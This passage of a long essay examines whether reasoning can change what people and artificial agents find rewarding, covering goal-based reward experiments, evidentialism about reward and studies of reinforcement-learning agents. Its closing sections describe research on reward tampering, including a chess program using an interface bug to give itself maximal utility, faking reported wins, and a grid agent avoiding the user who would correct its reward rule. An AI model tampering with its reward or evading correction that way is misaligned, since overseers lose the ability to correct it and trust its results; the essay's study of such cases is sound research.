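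They connect their proposal with what philosophers call value capture, in which people come to pursue a simple measure at the expense of the richer values it stood for. Someone who wants to be fit might aim for 10,000 steps a day and end up walking on a sore ankle to reach the number. If reaching it still pleased her after she stopped believing it had anything to do with fitness, she would have passed a devaluation test for wanting it for its own sake. But she would have come to want it that way through months of counting steps, and she would have used deliberation only to choose the target.

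### Rewarding the goal or rewarding the thing

A person can find it rewarding to reach a goal without valuing what she gets. Someone who searches a shop for its ugliest lamp as a joke present may be delighted to find it, although she would hate to have it in her own house.

*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) used this difference to reinterpret earlier research on choice. Experimenters usually ask people to choose the item they like best, so the most rewarding item is also the one that best meets the goal. Frömer and colleagues had people rate consumer goods, then showed them four at a time and asked for the best item in some blocks and the worst in others. They ran this with 30 people and again with 30 people in a scanner.

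When choosing the best of four items, people decided faster the more they liked the items overall. Earlier researchers had taken this pattern to mean that the prospect of reward speeds up decisions. But when choosing the worst item, people decided more slowly the more they liked the items overall. The same reversal appeared in a further study where participants received one of the products based on their choices.

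In the scanner, the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which researchers often treat as the brain's value network, became more active when the chosen item met the instruction much better than the others. How much more people liked the chosen item than the others made no detectable difference. However, activity in the network also followed how much people liked the four items overall, whichever instruction they had. Different parts of the striatum responded to liking and to the goal.

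So an instruction can reverse how part of the value network responds to the same goods, while another part still responds to how much people like them. As in the craving experiments, the measurements were taken before anyone received anything, so they don't test the reward signal itself.

Juechems and Summerfield hold that value comes from goals. On their view, an event is valuable because it narrows the gap between a person's current state and the state she is aiming for. For example, a runner who can manage 6 kilometres might want to manage 10. When she first runs 8, the gap shrinks from 4 to 2, so she gets a reward of 2. If she had been aiming for only 5, she would already have met her goal, and the same run would have brought no reward. Changing her goal changes the reward for the run, but not the rule that reward equals the reduction in the gap.

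The fractal experiments fit a simpler rule of this kind, in which R is 1 if the outcome meets the current goal and 0 otherwise. The rule could be innate and unchanging and still explain why a new fractal can work as a reward immediately, and why the same image can be rewarding on one trial and not on the next.

*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, which Molinaro and Collins also published in 2023, combines such a rule with ordinary rewards:

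r = ωm + (1 − ω)x

Here x is what the outcome is worth regardless of the goal, m is 1 if the person got the best outcome available and 0 otherwise, and ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight on meeting the goal. Their example is someone who orders chocolate ice cream and then notices pistachio, which she prefers. Suppose x is 0.6 for chocolate and ω is 0.5. If chocolate is the best flavour on sale, it is worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 to her. If pistachio is also on sale, m is 0 and the chocolate is worth only 0.3.

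Data that Bavard and colleagues had collected from 800 people show a similar effect. One option gave 10 points a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5, but participants had learned about it beside a better option. Another gave 1 point three-quarters of the time, for an average of 0.75, and had been the better of its pair. When participants later chose between the two, they picked the option worth more only 42 per cent of the time. This makes sense if picking the better of a pair had been rewarding in itself.

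Another possible explanation is that the brain rescales every outcome according to the best and worst available, without representing a goal. In Molinaro and Collins's comparison of five models, the goal model best fit about a third of the participants and the rescaling model about a fifth.

A fixed rule that rewards meeting goals therefore seems to explain the experiments without any change in R. An instruction can switch the goal on and off, so the goal is not just an input invented to keep R constant. But this rule would limit the influence of reasoning much less than a rule that rewarded only sugar and warmth. If the brain rewards whatever a person is aiming for, then reasoning that changes her aims also changes what rewards her, for as long as she has those aims. Reasoning could therefore decide much of what people find rewarding from one hour to the next without ever altering the reward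 rule.

### Learning without reward

People might also follow an instruction without getting any reward signal. In *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins (2025) told 90 people that their goal in some blocks was to get "+0" and not "+1". With two pictures to learn, participants chose the right key 83 per cent of the time when the goal was +0 and 90 per cent when it was +1. With six pictures, the figures were 71 and 75 per cent. So people could treat even a symbol of failure as success, but they chose correctly less often when they did.

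But the model that best described their choices combined working memory with a habit-like process and included no reward learning. The habit-like process strengthens any key a person presses for a picture, whether or not the key was right. This model fit better because participants with six pictures to learn tended to repeat their own errors, whereas someone learning from reward should avoid a wrong key she has already tried. On this account, a participant succeeds by remembering which key produced the outcome she had been instructed to get.

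The same model also fitted best when the goal was +1, so the result doesn't show that goals are worse than points at producing rewards. It suggests that this kind of task can't show much about reward signals, whatever people are working for. Molinaro and Collins likewise expect the reward-learning part of their 2026 model to partly reflect working memory. The claim that goals produce rewards therefore depends heavily on the brain signals that McDougle and colleagues found.

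### Pleasing the experimenter

Rigoli argues that conditioning and imitation can create new ends but doubts that instruction can. Although people often pursue an outcome because someone told them to, he says no research has yet shown that they want it for its own sake. They may want it as a means to social approval. Even if an instructed outcome did become an end, he thinks conditioning or imitation might explain it. The instruction links the outcome with approval, which could condition people to want it, and reveals what the speaker wants, which they could imitate.

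Reward-like brain signals can't show whether a goal adopted on instruction has become a reward in itself, because a fractal that leads someone to expect approval would produce a positive prediction error even if the fractal itself were worth nothing. A "+1" on a screen meets no bodily need, and participants may value it because high scores have pleased people before, so evidence that goals work like points doesn't show that they work like food.

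Molinaro and Collins's participants did the task online, with no experimenter present to please. That makes approval a less obvious motive, though people can still care what they imagine someone reading their results would think. The speed of the effect is a better argument against the suggestion about conditioning, because when the fractals changed on every trial, no particular fractal had time to become associated with approval. Rigoli could answer that the word "goal" already had that association and that each fractal acquired it from the word.

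### Where new goals come from

The goal-based view also has a theoretical problem, which de Font-Reaulx (2026) raises in *Evidentialism about Reward*. People acquire new ultimate goals, such as proving a famous mathematical conjecture, and the natural explanation is that they learn them. But learning requires a standard by which one result counts as better than another, and on the goal-based view, a person's ultimate goals are that standard. This leaves unclear what standard guided the person in learning those goals. If it was an earlier goal, the same problem arises for how they learned that one.

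One reply is that the series stops at rewards that evolution built in. A baby responds to milk and warmth before she has any goals in the relevant sense. The goal-based view would then be incomplete, but goals could still supply many of an adult's rewards. It wouldn't follow that an adult who pursues mathematics does so as a means to milk and warmth, because the cause of an end can differ from the end itself. Evolution probably gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar provides energy, but someone who enjoys a sweet usually isn't trying to get energy.

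Another reply is that people can adopt a goal without learning that it is better than the alternatives. Participants in the fractal experiments adopted the goal shown on the screen. A general readiness to do this, which could be innate, would explain their behaviour. But it doesn't explain why people accept some goals and refuse others. Someone deciding whether to devote ten years to a conjecture seems to compare possible goals against a standard, and defenders of the goal-based view have to say what that standard is. De Font-Reaulx rejects the view and treats reward signals as evidence about value.

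He also objects that goals people arrive at by reflection play a very different role from simple rewards such as calories. Frömer and colleagues' results suggest that a brain can respond to both, in partly different places. A defender could therefore accept the difference and say that reward has more than one source.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The closest evidence comes from the 93 people who kept the same two fractals throughout. Molinaro and Collins asked them how much they liked each fractal before the instructions, after they learned which was the goal, and at the end of the experiment. They started with no preference but came to like the goal fractal increasingly more than the other. By the end they had no more use for either, so some of this liking may have outlasted the goal. But people may have given the ratings they thought the labels implied, and nobody tested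 whether they would still make any effort to see the goal fractal.

A better experiment would start with people who have no preference between purple and yellow patterns. Each would toss a coin in private to decide which colour to aim for, and never tell anyone the result. They would then learn which keys produced which colour. If people learned to produce their target colour, approval for reaching the goal wouldn't explain it, because no one else would know what the goal was. They might still feel pleased with themselves, but that would be a reward for meeting a goal, as the fixed rule predicts.

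After several days of practice, the researchers would cancel the goal and give everyone a different task, such as counting tones. To rule out habit, new keys would produce purple or yellow patterns unrelated to the task.

A preference for the key that produced the old goal colour could still come from a stored value, as with conditioned reinforcers, so the researchers would have to keep showing the patterns for a long time to see whether the preference faded.

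| Explanation | Secret goal | New key after the goal is cancelled | After many more appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for reaching the goal | Little or no learning | No preference | No preference |
| Fixed reward for meeting any current goal | Learning | No preference | No preference |
| Stored value of the colour | Learning | Preference for the old goal colour | Preference fades |
| Changed reward rule | Learning | Preference for the old goal colour | Preference lasts |

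Even a lasting preference might come from practice, since these participants would have seen their colour hundreds of times just after getting something right. To test this, another group could choose a colour in the same way and spend the same days planning how to get it, but see no patterns until the goal was cancelled. If they also kept choosing the key that produced their colour long after they had any reason to, then thinking about a goal would have been enough to change the reward rule.

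## Reward signals as evidence about value

De Font-Reaulx proposes that people choose new goals by a standard he calls basic value. On his view, which he calls evidentialism, a reward signal is only evidence about basic value, and reasoning can supply further evidence. A person could therefore reason her way to a new valuation while her reward signals stayed the same.

De Font-Reaulx's argument starts from the two roles of reward in textbook reinforcement learning. Reward signals teach the agent by producing prediction errors, and their long-run total is what the agent aims to maximize. In a person, these roles have conflicting requirements. A teaching signal should be simple enough for evolution to have built it in, like a response to sugar. But the aim should be whatever the person is ultimately trying to achieve, and few people would say their ultimate aim is to get sugar. He calls this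 conflict the puzzle of reward.

### Nativism

Nativists think rewards are innate signals set off by a few kinds of stimulus, such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Everything else, such as a $20 bill or a sound that precedes cheese, gets its value from the signals it leads someone to expect. According to de Font-Reaulx, much of neuroscience assumes this view. If this view is right, deliberation can find better ways to set off the signals but can't change what sets them off.

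De Font-Reaulx grants that innate signals are well suited to teaching but has two objections to treating them as the aim. One is that nativism turns science and love into mere means to food, sex and safety. A nativist could reply that innate rewards also include company and finding things out. An astronomer's work could then reward her directly. The reply is plausible for curiosity in general, but less so for a particular concern such as fairness to one's tenants.

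His other objection is that if the signal itself is the aim, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. People sometimes live a little like this, as when they scroll compulsively through bad news, but they regard it as a disorder and can resist it on reflection. A nativist could reply that the aim is food and company, not the signals they produce, and that someone who judged a life of button-pressing by that aim would reject it. This is a good reply, but it separates the signal from the aim, which is half of what de Font-Reaulx proposes.

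### A doughnut of unknown worth

He compares reward with the perception of distance. Light from a tree produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away the tree is. He thinks a doughnut similarly produces a reward signal, which the brain uses to estimate the doughnut's basic value. UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, the programme of the meeting where he presented the view, calls such evidence "pre-reflective" because it arrives before the person has thought about anything.

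In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′. The agent can't observe θ. After each step it receives an observation o, which may be a reward signal, and which has probability P(o | s, a, s′, θ). The agent's belief b(θ) says how probable it considers each possible θ, and Bayes' rule updates the belief:

b_new(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × b(θ)

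The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent then estimates an option's value by averaging what the option would be worth under each possible θ, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose the woman in the bakery thinks that a doughnut's basic value is either +4 or −2, with equal probability. Her estimate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.0. She takes a bite and it tastes pleasant. She thinks a pleasant taste has probability 0.9 if the doughnut is worth +4, and 0.6 if it is worth −2. Her probability for +4 therefore rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6, and her estimate rises to 1.6.

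Then she reads "600 calories" on the label. She would expect such a label with probability 0.2 on a doughnut worth +4 and 0.8 on one worth −2. The probability of +4 falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 0.27, and her estimate falls to about −0.36. She now wants to put the doughnut down. Her estimate has changed twice, but θ and the rule that turned the taste into a pleasant signal have stayed the same.

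De Font-Reaulx uses the calorie label to illustrate how reflection can revise a valuation from the top down. But a nativist can explain the example just as well. If 600 calories make weight gain and backache more likely, the woman expects worse signals later, and ordinary planning lowers the doughnut's value, as it did for Nora and the pastry.

The two views lead to different predictions if the woman instead learns that the baker sprays every doughnut with a harmless flavouring, which makes good and bad ones equally likely to taste pleasant. The taste is then no evidence of quality, and she has only the label to go on, so the probability of +4 is 0.2 and her estimate drops to −0.8. Yet the doughnut will taste as good as before, so a nativist who treats the signal as the aim has no reason to expect her to want it less. An experimenter could test this by telling people that an additive causes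 their enjoyment of a drink, then checking whether they work less hard for it while enjoying it as much. The experimenter should tell another group that the additive affects only the colour, since people may simply dislike additives.

### When experience leads to the right value

A brain needn't apply Bayes' rule to learn this way. De Font-Reaulx points out that ordinary temporal-difference learning can use the observation o in place of the reward r. The estimates converge on the true long-run values if the signal is unbiased, meaning that for each kind of step its average equals the step's basic value. This result also assumes that the agent stores a separate value for each situation, keeps revisiting those situations, and lets the learning rate α shrink over time so that the estimates settle. Textbook reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal has no error, which is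 de Font-Reaulx's reply to doubts that his theory still counts as reinforcement learning.

Suppose a doughnut's basic value is −2, and eating one produces a signal of −5 half the time and +1 the other half. Each signal is off by 3, but the average is −2 and the estimate ends up there. If the signal instead responds only to sugar and is always +3, then with α at 0.5 and nothing of value to follow, the estimate goes from 0 to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and more doughnuts bring it closer to 3. De Font-Reaulx gives this sort of case as the one where learning fails, because basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar.

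A Bayesian agent that knew about the bias could correct for it. But it too would go wrong if it assumed the sugar signal was accurate, or if the true value was not among those it considered. The woman considered only +4 and −2, so no evidence could lead her to conclude that the doughnut was worth −6.

### What fixes basic value

These results assume that there is a true θ. De Font-Reaulx says little about what makes it true, because he defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who seeks holiness in everything he does. We can explain Kurt's whole psychology by what he considers holy, even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats it as a separate question whether anything makes estimates of basic value accurate.

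But evidentialism needs an answer to that question. If nothing is holy, no feeling Kurt has on a pilgrimage can be a good or bad guide to how holy the pilgrimage is. His mind would treat the feeling as evidence, but the feeling wouldn't be evidence of anything. Likewise, we can't call the sugar signal biased unless there is a fact about the doughnut's worth that the signal could misrepresent.

Biology could supply the fact about value that reward signals are evidence for. In *On Valence*, Carruthers argues that the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling represents adaptive value, roughly, how much something helps or harms the organism's biological success. He rejects the rival theory that it is a kind of command, such as "more of this!". Evidentialists have reason to hope he is right, because a command can't be accurate or inaccurate. If adaptive value also fixed θ, reflection could reveal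 θ but never change it, and an artificial sweetener would be misleading in a clear sense. But then a couple who thought carefully, decided not to have children and never regretted it might have badly misjudged basic value, which would be a strange thing to say about what they were ultimately after.

Alternatively, θ may depend on what a person would care about after ideal reflection. This fits the couple better, but it weakens the claim that reflection only discovers basic value. Suppose, as Velleman's objection to Brandt allows, that the woman would become permanently indifferent to doughnuts if she pictured sugar cubes first, but fond of them if she pictured melting glaze first. Her reflection would then help determine θ.

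θ might instead be whatever the mind pursues, in which case "basic value" is only a name for what the mind pursues. Reflection cut the weight Ruth gave to sweetness from 10 to 0.4. De Font-Reaulx would have to say that the basic value of sweetness stayed the same and that Ruth revised her estimate of it. Someone else could say that her reward rule changed. If the only evidence is that she refuses pastries, his claim that basic value never changes is no better than the wider rule R*, which stays constant because it counts every change as an input.

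The theory has more content if Ruth's valuation behaves like an estimate in other ways. She should be more curious about foods whose worth she is unsure of, and avoid decisions she couldn't reverse if she turned out to be wrong. New evidence should affect her less when she already has a lot of it. She should also discount pleasure she knows comes from an unreliable source. Researchers could look for all of this without first settling what θ is.

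Evidentialism also changes the dispute about basic desires. De Font-Reaulx holds that nothing has purely terminal or purely instrumental value, because every motivational state tracks expected basic value. If so, reasoning could reshape any particular desire, including the desire to prove a conjecture or to see one's children do well. A follower of Hume could accept this and add that the mind's pursuit of basic value is itself an aim that reasoning did not produce.

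### Liking as an early draft

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, gives a more specific account of how the pleasure of a taste can be evidence about a food's value. Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish this immediate pleasure, which they call "liking", from "wanting", the taste's power to motivate. In animals, researchers usually measure liking by movements of the mouth and face. Dayan argues that brains have both because the gut takes a long time to assess the nutrients an animal needs from food, and by then it is hard to work out which choice was responsible for them. On his account, liking gives the animal a quick estimate of the gut's later assessment.

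Dayan models the guess with a technique called potential-based shaping, which adds a term to the prediction error. Write L(s) for the guess in situation s and leave out discounting:

δ = r + [L(s′) − L(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

When a sweet taste arrives, L rises and the error is immediately positive. When digestion ends, L returns to zero, which removes what it had added, so Dayan compares liking to a loan.

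For example, suppose an animal sees a food, tastes it and then digests it. The taste raises L from 0 to 2, the learning rate is 0.5, and all learned values start at 0. If digestion yields a reward of 2, it repays the loan exactly, and the learned value of seeing the food rises to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 over three meals and approaches 2. If the food is sweet but has no nutrients, digestion yields 0, and the loss of L produces an error of −2 after the first taste. The value of seeing the food is 1 after each of the first two meals, because the error lowers the learned value of the taste before it affects the value of seeing the food. The value of seeing the food then falls to 0.75, 0.5 and about 0.31, and eventually to 0, although the food still tastes just as sweet.

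In Dayan's simulation, a very sweet food without nutrients quickly became attractive and then lost its appeal, while a nutritious food that wasn't sweet gained value slowly and ended up worth the most. He knew of no experiment that had tested this combination of foods. Related evidence comes from experiments in which an animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach. Dayan takes these to show that the gut's assessment drives long-run consumption, while the mouth provides the immediate pleasure.

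Experience can change liking itself, as when illness puts an animal off a taste. But Dayan reports that learning how nutritious a food is changes liking far less than wanting. This fits the evidentialist view, in which an estimate of value can change while the signal it is based on stays the same.

Dayan's model doesn't support the idea that argument can change the estimate, because the correction comes from the gut. The gut's signal isn't always accurate either. Fructose can taste sweeter than glucose, and the liver can turn it into fat, yet the gut apparently produces little wanting for it. Dayan suggests that the environment may supply no reward at all. Evolution may instead have given animals an internal estimate of something like expected lifetime, based on how well fed and hydrated they are. Changes in this estimate would act as rewards, and both the mouth and the gut would provide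 evidence about survival. A person who knew this could still choose to risk her life for a friend, so expected lifetime seems more plausible as what these signals track than as everything she aims at.

### Why a craving can survive an argument

De Font-Reaulx builds on a theory that the philosopher Chandra Sripada calls valuationism. In a talk summarised in the University of Oslo's *Human Agent Architecture Has a Valuationist Structure*, Sripada claims that people always act on the basis of value representations. These are roughly numbers that stand for how good or bad each available response is, and they don't contain concepts. Sripada thinks philosophers' usual explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are superficial by comparison.

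If value representations contain no concepts, it isn't obvious how an argument could change one. "This doughnut has 600 calories" is a thought with parts, from which someone can infer other thoughts. For an argument to make the doughnut less appealing, one of these thoughts must eventually lower the number that represents its value. De Font-Reaulx says inference can revise value representations directly, but he doesn't describe how. Perhaps the woman imagines eating the doughnut and feeling heavy afterwards, and the imagined outcome adjusts the number. If so, an argument would affect her desires only as far as it changed what she imagined.

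The experiment by Dabas and colleagues suggests that this adjustment can happen regardless of evidence. Participants knew that the pleasant scenes were invented, but their liking for the people in them still rose after the researchers subtracted changes in liking for people who hadn't appeared in the task. This is hard to reconcile with de Font-Reaulx's claim that we can disregard misleading reward signals once we know their source, as we can with an optical illusion.

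Evidentialism can explain some stubborn desires as well-supported estimates. Suppose the woman had eaten ten pleasant doughnuts before she saw the label, and treated each as separate evidence. Each pleasant taste multiplies the odds of +4 by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so after ten the odds are about 58 to 1 and her estimate is about 3.90. In the earlier case, the label cut her estimate from 1.6 to −0.36, but here it would lower it only to 3.61.

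But this describes someone the argument has failed to convince. The harder case is a smoker who is fully convinced that he should stop but still craves a cigarette. A single estimate can't be both high and low, so evidentialists need at least two. They could adapt the comparison with illusions to this case. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. A craving might persist in the same way if it is a valuation produced by a system that learns from signals and doesn't have access to the person's conclusions. The experiment by Atlas's team, in which instructions affected other regions but not the amygdala, makes such a division credible for threats.

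The problem is that the theory then fits either result. If the label reduces the woman's desire, evidentialists can say that inference revised her estimate, and if it doesn't, they can say that the desire is like an illusion. To predict which will happen, they would have to say which valuations inference can change, and the idea of evidence alone doesn't settle that. *When will's wont wants wanting* (Dayan, 2021) analyzes conflicts between temptation and long-term goals using distinctions that could help, including the one between planning and stored values. A craving based on a stored value should persist despite argument until experience or imagination retrains the value, while one based on planning should change as soon as the plan does.

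Giving in to a craving doesn't always mean the craving was too strong for argument to overcome. The title of Sripada's 2021 paper on addiction attributes impaired control to distorted thinking and unreliable self-control, not to compulsive desires. Suppose a smoker has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others. Over 100 urges, he has about a 63 per cent chance of giving in at least once, although no single urge is hard to resist. If he did give in, we would learn little from his lapse about whether an argument against smoking had changed how much he valued it.

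### Values in the choice of possibilities

Sripada also thinks his theory gives us a new way to criticise people, by asking whether their value representations are accurate. He thinks this criticism extends to what they attend to. Attention has an even larger role if, as Aronowitz holds, people's values lie partly in how they divide up their options.

One of Aronowitz's examples is Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds. When he buys windows, he asks whether to get single or double glazing. Single glazing is slightly worse for birds on average, so he chooses double. He knows that a visible coating protects birds far better, but he doesn't sort his options by coating. Suppose single-glazed windows kill five birds a year on average and double-glazed ones four, while coated windows kill one and uncoated ones eight. By sorting windows by glazing rather than coating, Hamza saves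 one bird a year instead of seven.

On the usual view, Hamza cares fully about birds and has planned badly. Aronowitz thinks that if he consistently fails to sort his options in ways that matter to birds, he is ambivalent, because he cares about them in his explicit values but not in how he divides up the world. The usual view better suits some other agents, such as a robot built to walk through hedge mazes. An engineer can fix the robot's rewards and then work out which features of a maze it should represent, so anything we could learn about its values from its map was already in its rewards.

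There is good evidence that people's divisions don't simply follow from their current rewards. Aronowitz cites a study in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, and the French speakers were more likely to mark a new event at that point. But the study is weak evidence that divisions contain values, because it doesn't suggest that French speakers care more about turning corners. The case that divisions contain values rests more on examples like Masha, and Aronowitz says she could find no research on whether people's former values survive in the way they divide up their options.

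If Aronowitz is right, ordinary factual learning could give a person a reason to change their values. In another of her examples, Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends so much time making plans with a brother who does that he picks up his brother's categories. Aronowitz thinks Zaid now has a reason to start caring about birds, because it is better to have coherent values. She isn't sure others will find this intuitive. The demand for coherence is also weaker than it looks, since Zaid could meet it just as well by dropping the categories.

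Aronowitz calls it learning when new categories like these change the reward system, but Zaid's case doesn't establish that they do. Someone who sorts windows by their coating may buy the safer ones out of habit and feel nothing when he sees a dead bird on the patio. Zaid also absorbed his categories from his brother rather than forming them through deliberation. A closer test would be someone who learned the same categories from a field guide, never met a birdwatcher, and later found that an unharmed bird at the window pleased her.

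## Reward functions in artificial agents

A program's reward rule is often a few lines of code that an engineer can check for changes, whereas nobody can yet look into a person's brain and see whether new categories have changed her reward rule.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Such a program plans by using this rule to compare possible sequences of moves. If it discovers a wall across its route, the value of that plan falls, as the value of opening the fridge did, but a diamond in the goal area still adds 1 to the reward.

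Planning uses the reward rule without changing it because the programmer connected the parts that way. This doesn't hold for reasoning in general. The programmer could add a line that permanently sets the reward for diamonds to 0 once the planner concludes that they are useless. An agent whose reasoning changes its reward rule is therefore possible, and we need to know which agents contain anything like that line.

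Writing down a reward rule also limits what an agent can aim at. According to the reward hypothesis, any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a single number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is true only of goals that meet five conditions. One of them, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Someone who can't say whether a walk on the beach is better than breakfast, and who wouldn't call them equally good, doesn't meet it. If she thinks it over and comes to prefer the walk, she hasn't changed a reward rule of this kind, because no such rule described her preferences before.

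Reward functions also often combine what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. A designer who wants fewer accidents in a warehouse might give a robot a reward of 1 for each warning sign it puts up. She wants the signs only as a means of preventing accidents, but the robot treats them as an end and would keep putting them up after everyone had stopped reading them. It would pass a devaluation test for wanting signs for their own sake, as a result of the designer's reasoning rather than its own.

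### Evolution as the designer

Evolution may have set rewards for animals much as a programmer does for an artificial agent. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the best reward rule for a type of agent as the one that produces the highest average fitness across a range of environments when the agent learns from it over a lifetime. The designer therefore uses fitness to choose the reward rule, and the agent receives only the reward.

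In Singh and colleagues' first simulation, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed from one environment to the next. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 reward rules over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best rule gave 0.5 or 1 when the agent wasn't hungry, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 when it was both. So the rule penalised thirst, even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Rules that made relief from thirst too rewarding did worse, because the agents didn't eat often enough.

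In a second simulation the food was in boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best rule made opening boxes rewarding from the start, so agents practised on empty boxes for 10,000 steps and were ready when the food came. These agents opened boxes for the sake of opening them, although the behaviour was a means to fitness.

Each agent also learned where its own food and water were. Singh and colleagues propose that reward rules capture what stays the same across environments and that learned values capture what is particular to one. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation closer to natural evolution, in which agents inherit slightly mutated reward functions from their parents and die of old age or hunger.

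This would explain why thinking has so little effect on a taste for sugar. But these agents couldn't revise their reward rules during their lives, so the simulations don't show that evolution favors a fixed rule over a revisable one. If what helped an animal survive changed within its lifetime, and the animal could work this out, a revisable rule might do better. It would also be risky, since an animal that could use reasoning to stop finding thirst unpleasant would probably leave few descendants.

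### Whether an agent would rewrite its own rule

A program that can act on the computer it runs on might be able to change its own reward rule. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask whether it would in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action includes both something to do in the world and a utility function (a slightly more general kind of reward rule) to have from the next step onwards. The agent can therefore change its rule by choosing to, which people cannot do with a taste for sugar.

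Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and its current reward function gives a reward of 1 for each red coin it collects. If it keeps this function, it will collect 10 red coins. If it switches to a function that rewards blue coins instead, also at 1 each, it will collect 15 blue coins and no red ones. It could also install a function that gives a reward of 1 at every step whatever happens, and then it would have no reason to collect anything.

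| Choice | Score by the current rule | Score by whatever rule is then installed | Score by the current rule if the agent assumes its behaviour won't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the red rule | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Switch to blue | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Switch to a rule that pays for everything | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it judges the future by its current rule and foresees how a new rule would change its behaviour. A realistic agent keeps the red rule, because keeping it scores 10 and switching scores 0. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the rule it will have at that step, so it prefers the rule that rewards everything. An ignorant agent uses its current rule but assumes that it will go on collecting red coins whichever rule it chooses. It therefore expects 10 from every choice and might switch by accident.

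The paper proves general versions of these results and illustrates them with a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. The program can give itself the highest possible utility, whatever happens on the board, by typing a certain command. A hedonistic program would type it, but a realistic one wouldn't, because afterwards it would have no reason to win at chess. *Model-based Utility Functions (2011)* had reached a similar conclusion about agents that change their rule only when the change strictly increases expected value.

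The proof covers changes to the rule but not to the information it receives. Even a realistic chess program might alter the chess software to report wins that hadn't happened. In the formula r = R(φ(o), g), this change would corrupt φ but not R.

Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly a tautology that a realistic agent does well by its original rule. The contrast between the three agents is more informative. All of them can reason well from their assumptions, so whether an agent keeps its reward rule depends on which rule it uses to judge the change, not on intelligence alone. The hedonistic agent reasons its way to a new rule without discovering that anything in the world is better than it thought.

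### When the current rule favours a different one

An agent that judges by its current reward rule won't always keep that rule. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues spell out the assumptions behind the argument that it would. One is that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose instead that a collector reads the agent's code and gives 12 red coins to any agent with a rule for collecting blue ones. Under the red rule, switching to blue is then worth 12, while keeping the red rule is worth only 10. A realistic agent would switch, and would then pursue blue coins for their own sake.

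Schmidtz's young man, who decides he needs a vocation and chooses medicine, is in a similar position. His present desires give him reason to come to care about patients for their own sake, but he can't install that concern the way the agent installs a rule.

The argument also assumes that the rule assigns value only to states of the world, not to which rule the agent has. People often don't fit this assumption. A man who craves applause may wish he didn't, and if that wish is strong enough, his current desires as a whole favor losing the craving.

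Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent's behavior depends on how it plans. In another version of the grid, the agent starts with a faulty rule that rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If it passes the user, she corrects the rule. It can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent, which maximizes whatever reward it will receive, sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A realistic agent avoids both the user and the tiles, and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its rule would never change has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles, so it ends up with the corrected rule and collects diamonds, as she intended. This indifference allows someone to correct an ignorant agent, though it could also lead the agent to damage itself.

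Small details of the learning method may determine which type an agent resembles. The SARSA algorithm learns from the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning learns from the best action available. According to Everitt and colleagues, earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA naturally take future changes to the rule into account and that Q-learning naturally ignores them.

In the grid, the agent uses reasoning to decide what to do, but it has to walk to a tile to change its rule. Similarly, a person might choose to drink unsweetened tea until they like it. Something like deliberation alone changes the rule only in the 2016 model, where choosing a rule is enough to have it.

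### Aims that differ from the reward rule

Each agent described so far aims at whatever some reward rule scores highly. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning usually won't do this. In his view, reward strengthens whatever processing led to it, which needn't produce an agent that seeks reward.

Suppose an engineer rewards a robot for picking up red coins. Training strengthens its tendencies to notice red things and reach for them. Later the robot learns that a hidden switch would produce the same reward signal without any coins. It has never earned a reward by pressing the switch, so it may have no tendency to press it. If it has come to aim at coins, it also has a reason not to press the switch, because the resulting rewards would train it to press switches instead of picking up coins. This is the realistic agent's argument, except that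 the robot is protecting an aim it learned rather than the engineer's rule.

One objection is that training favours whatever earns the most reward. When collecting coins and getting reward require different actions, a robot that aims at reward will score higher, so training should select for it. But this can happen only if such situations arise during training and the robot tries the more rewarding option. The online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a further objection from the writer gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

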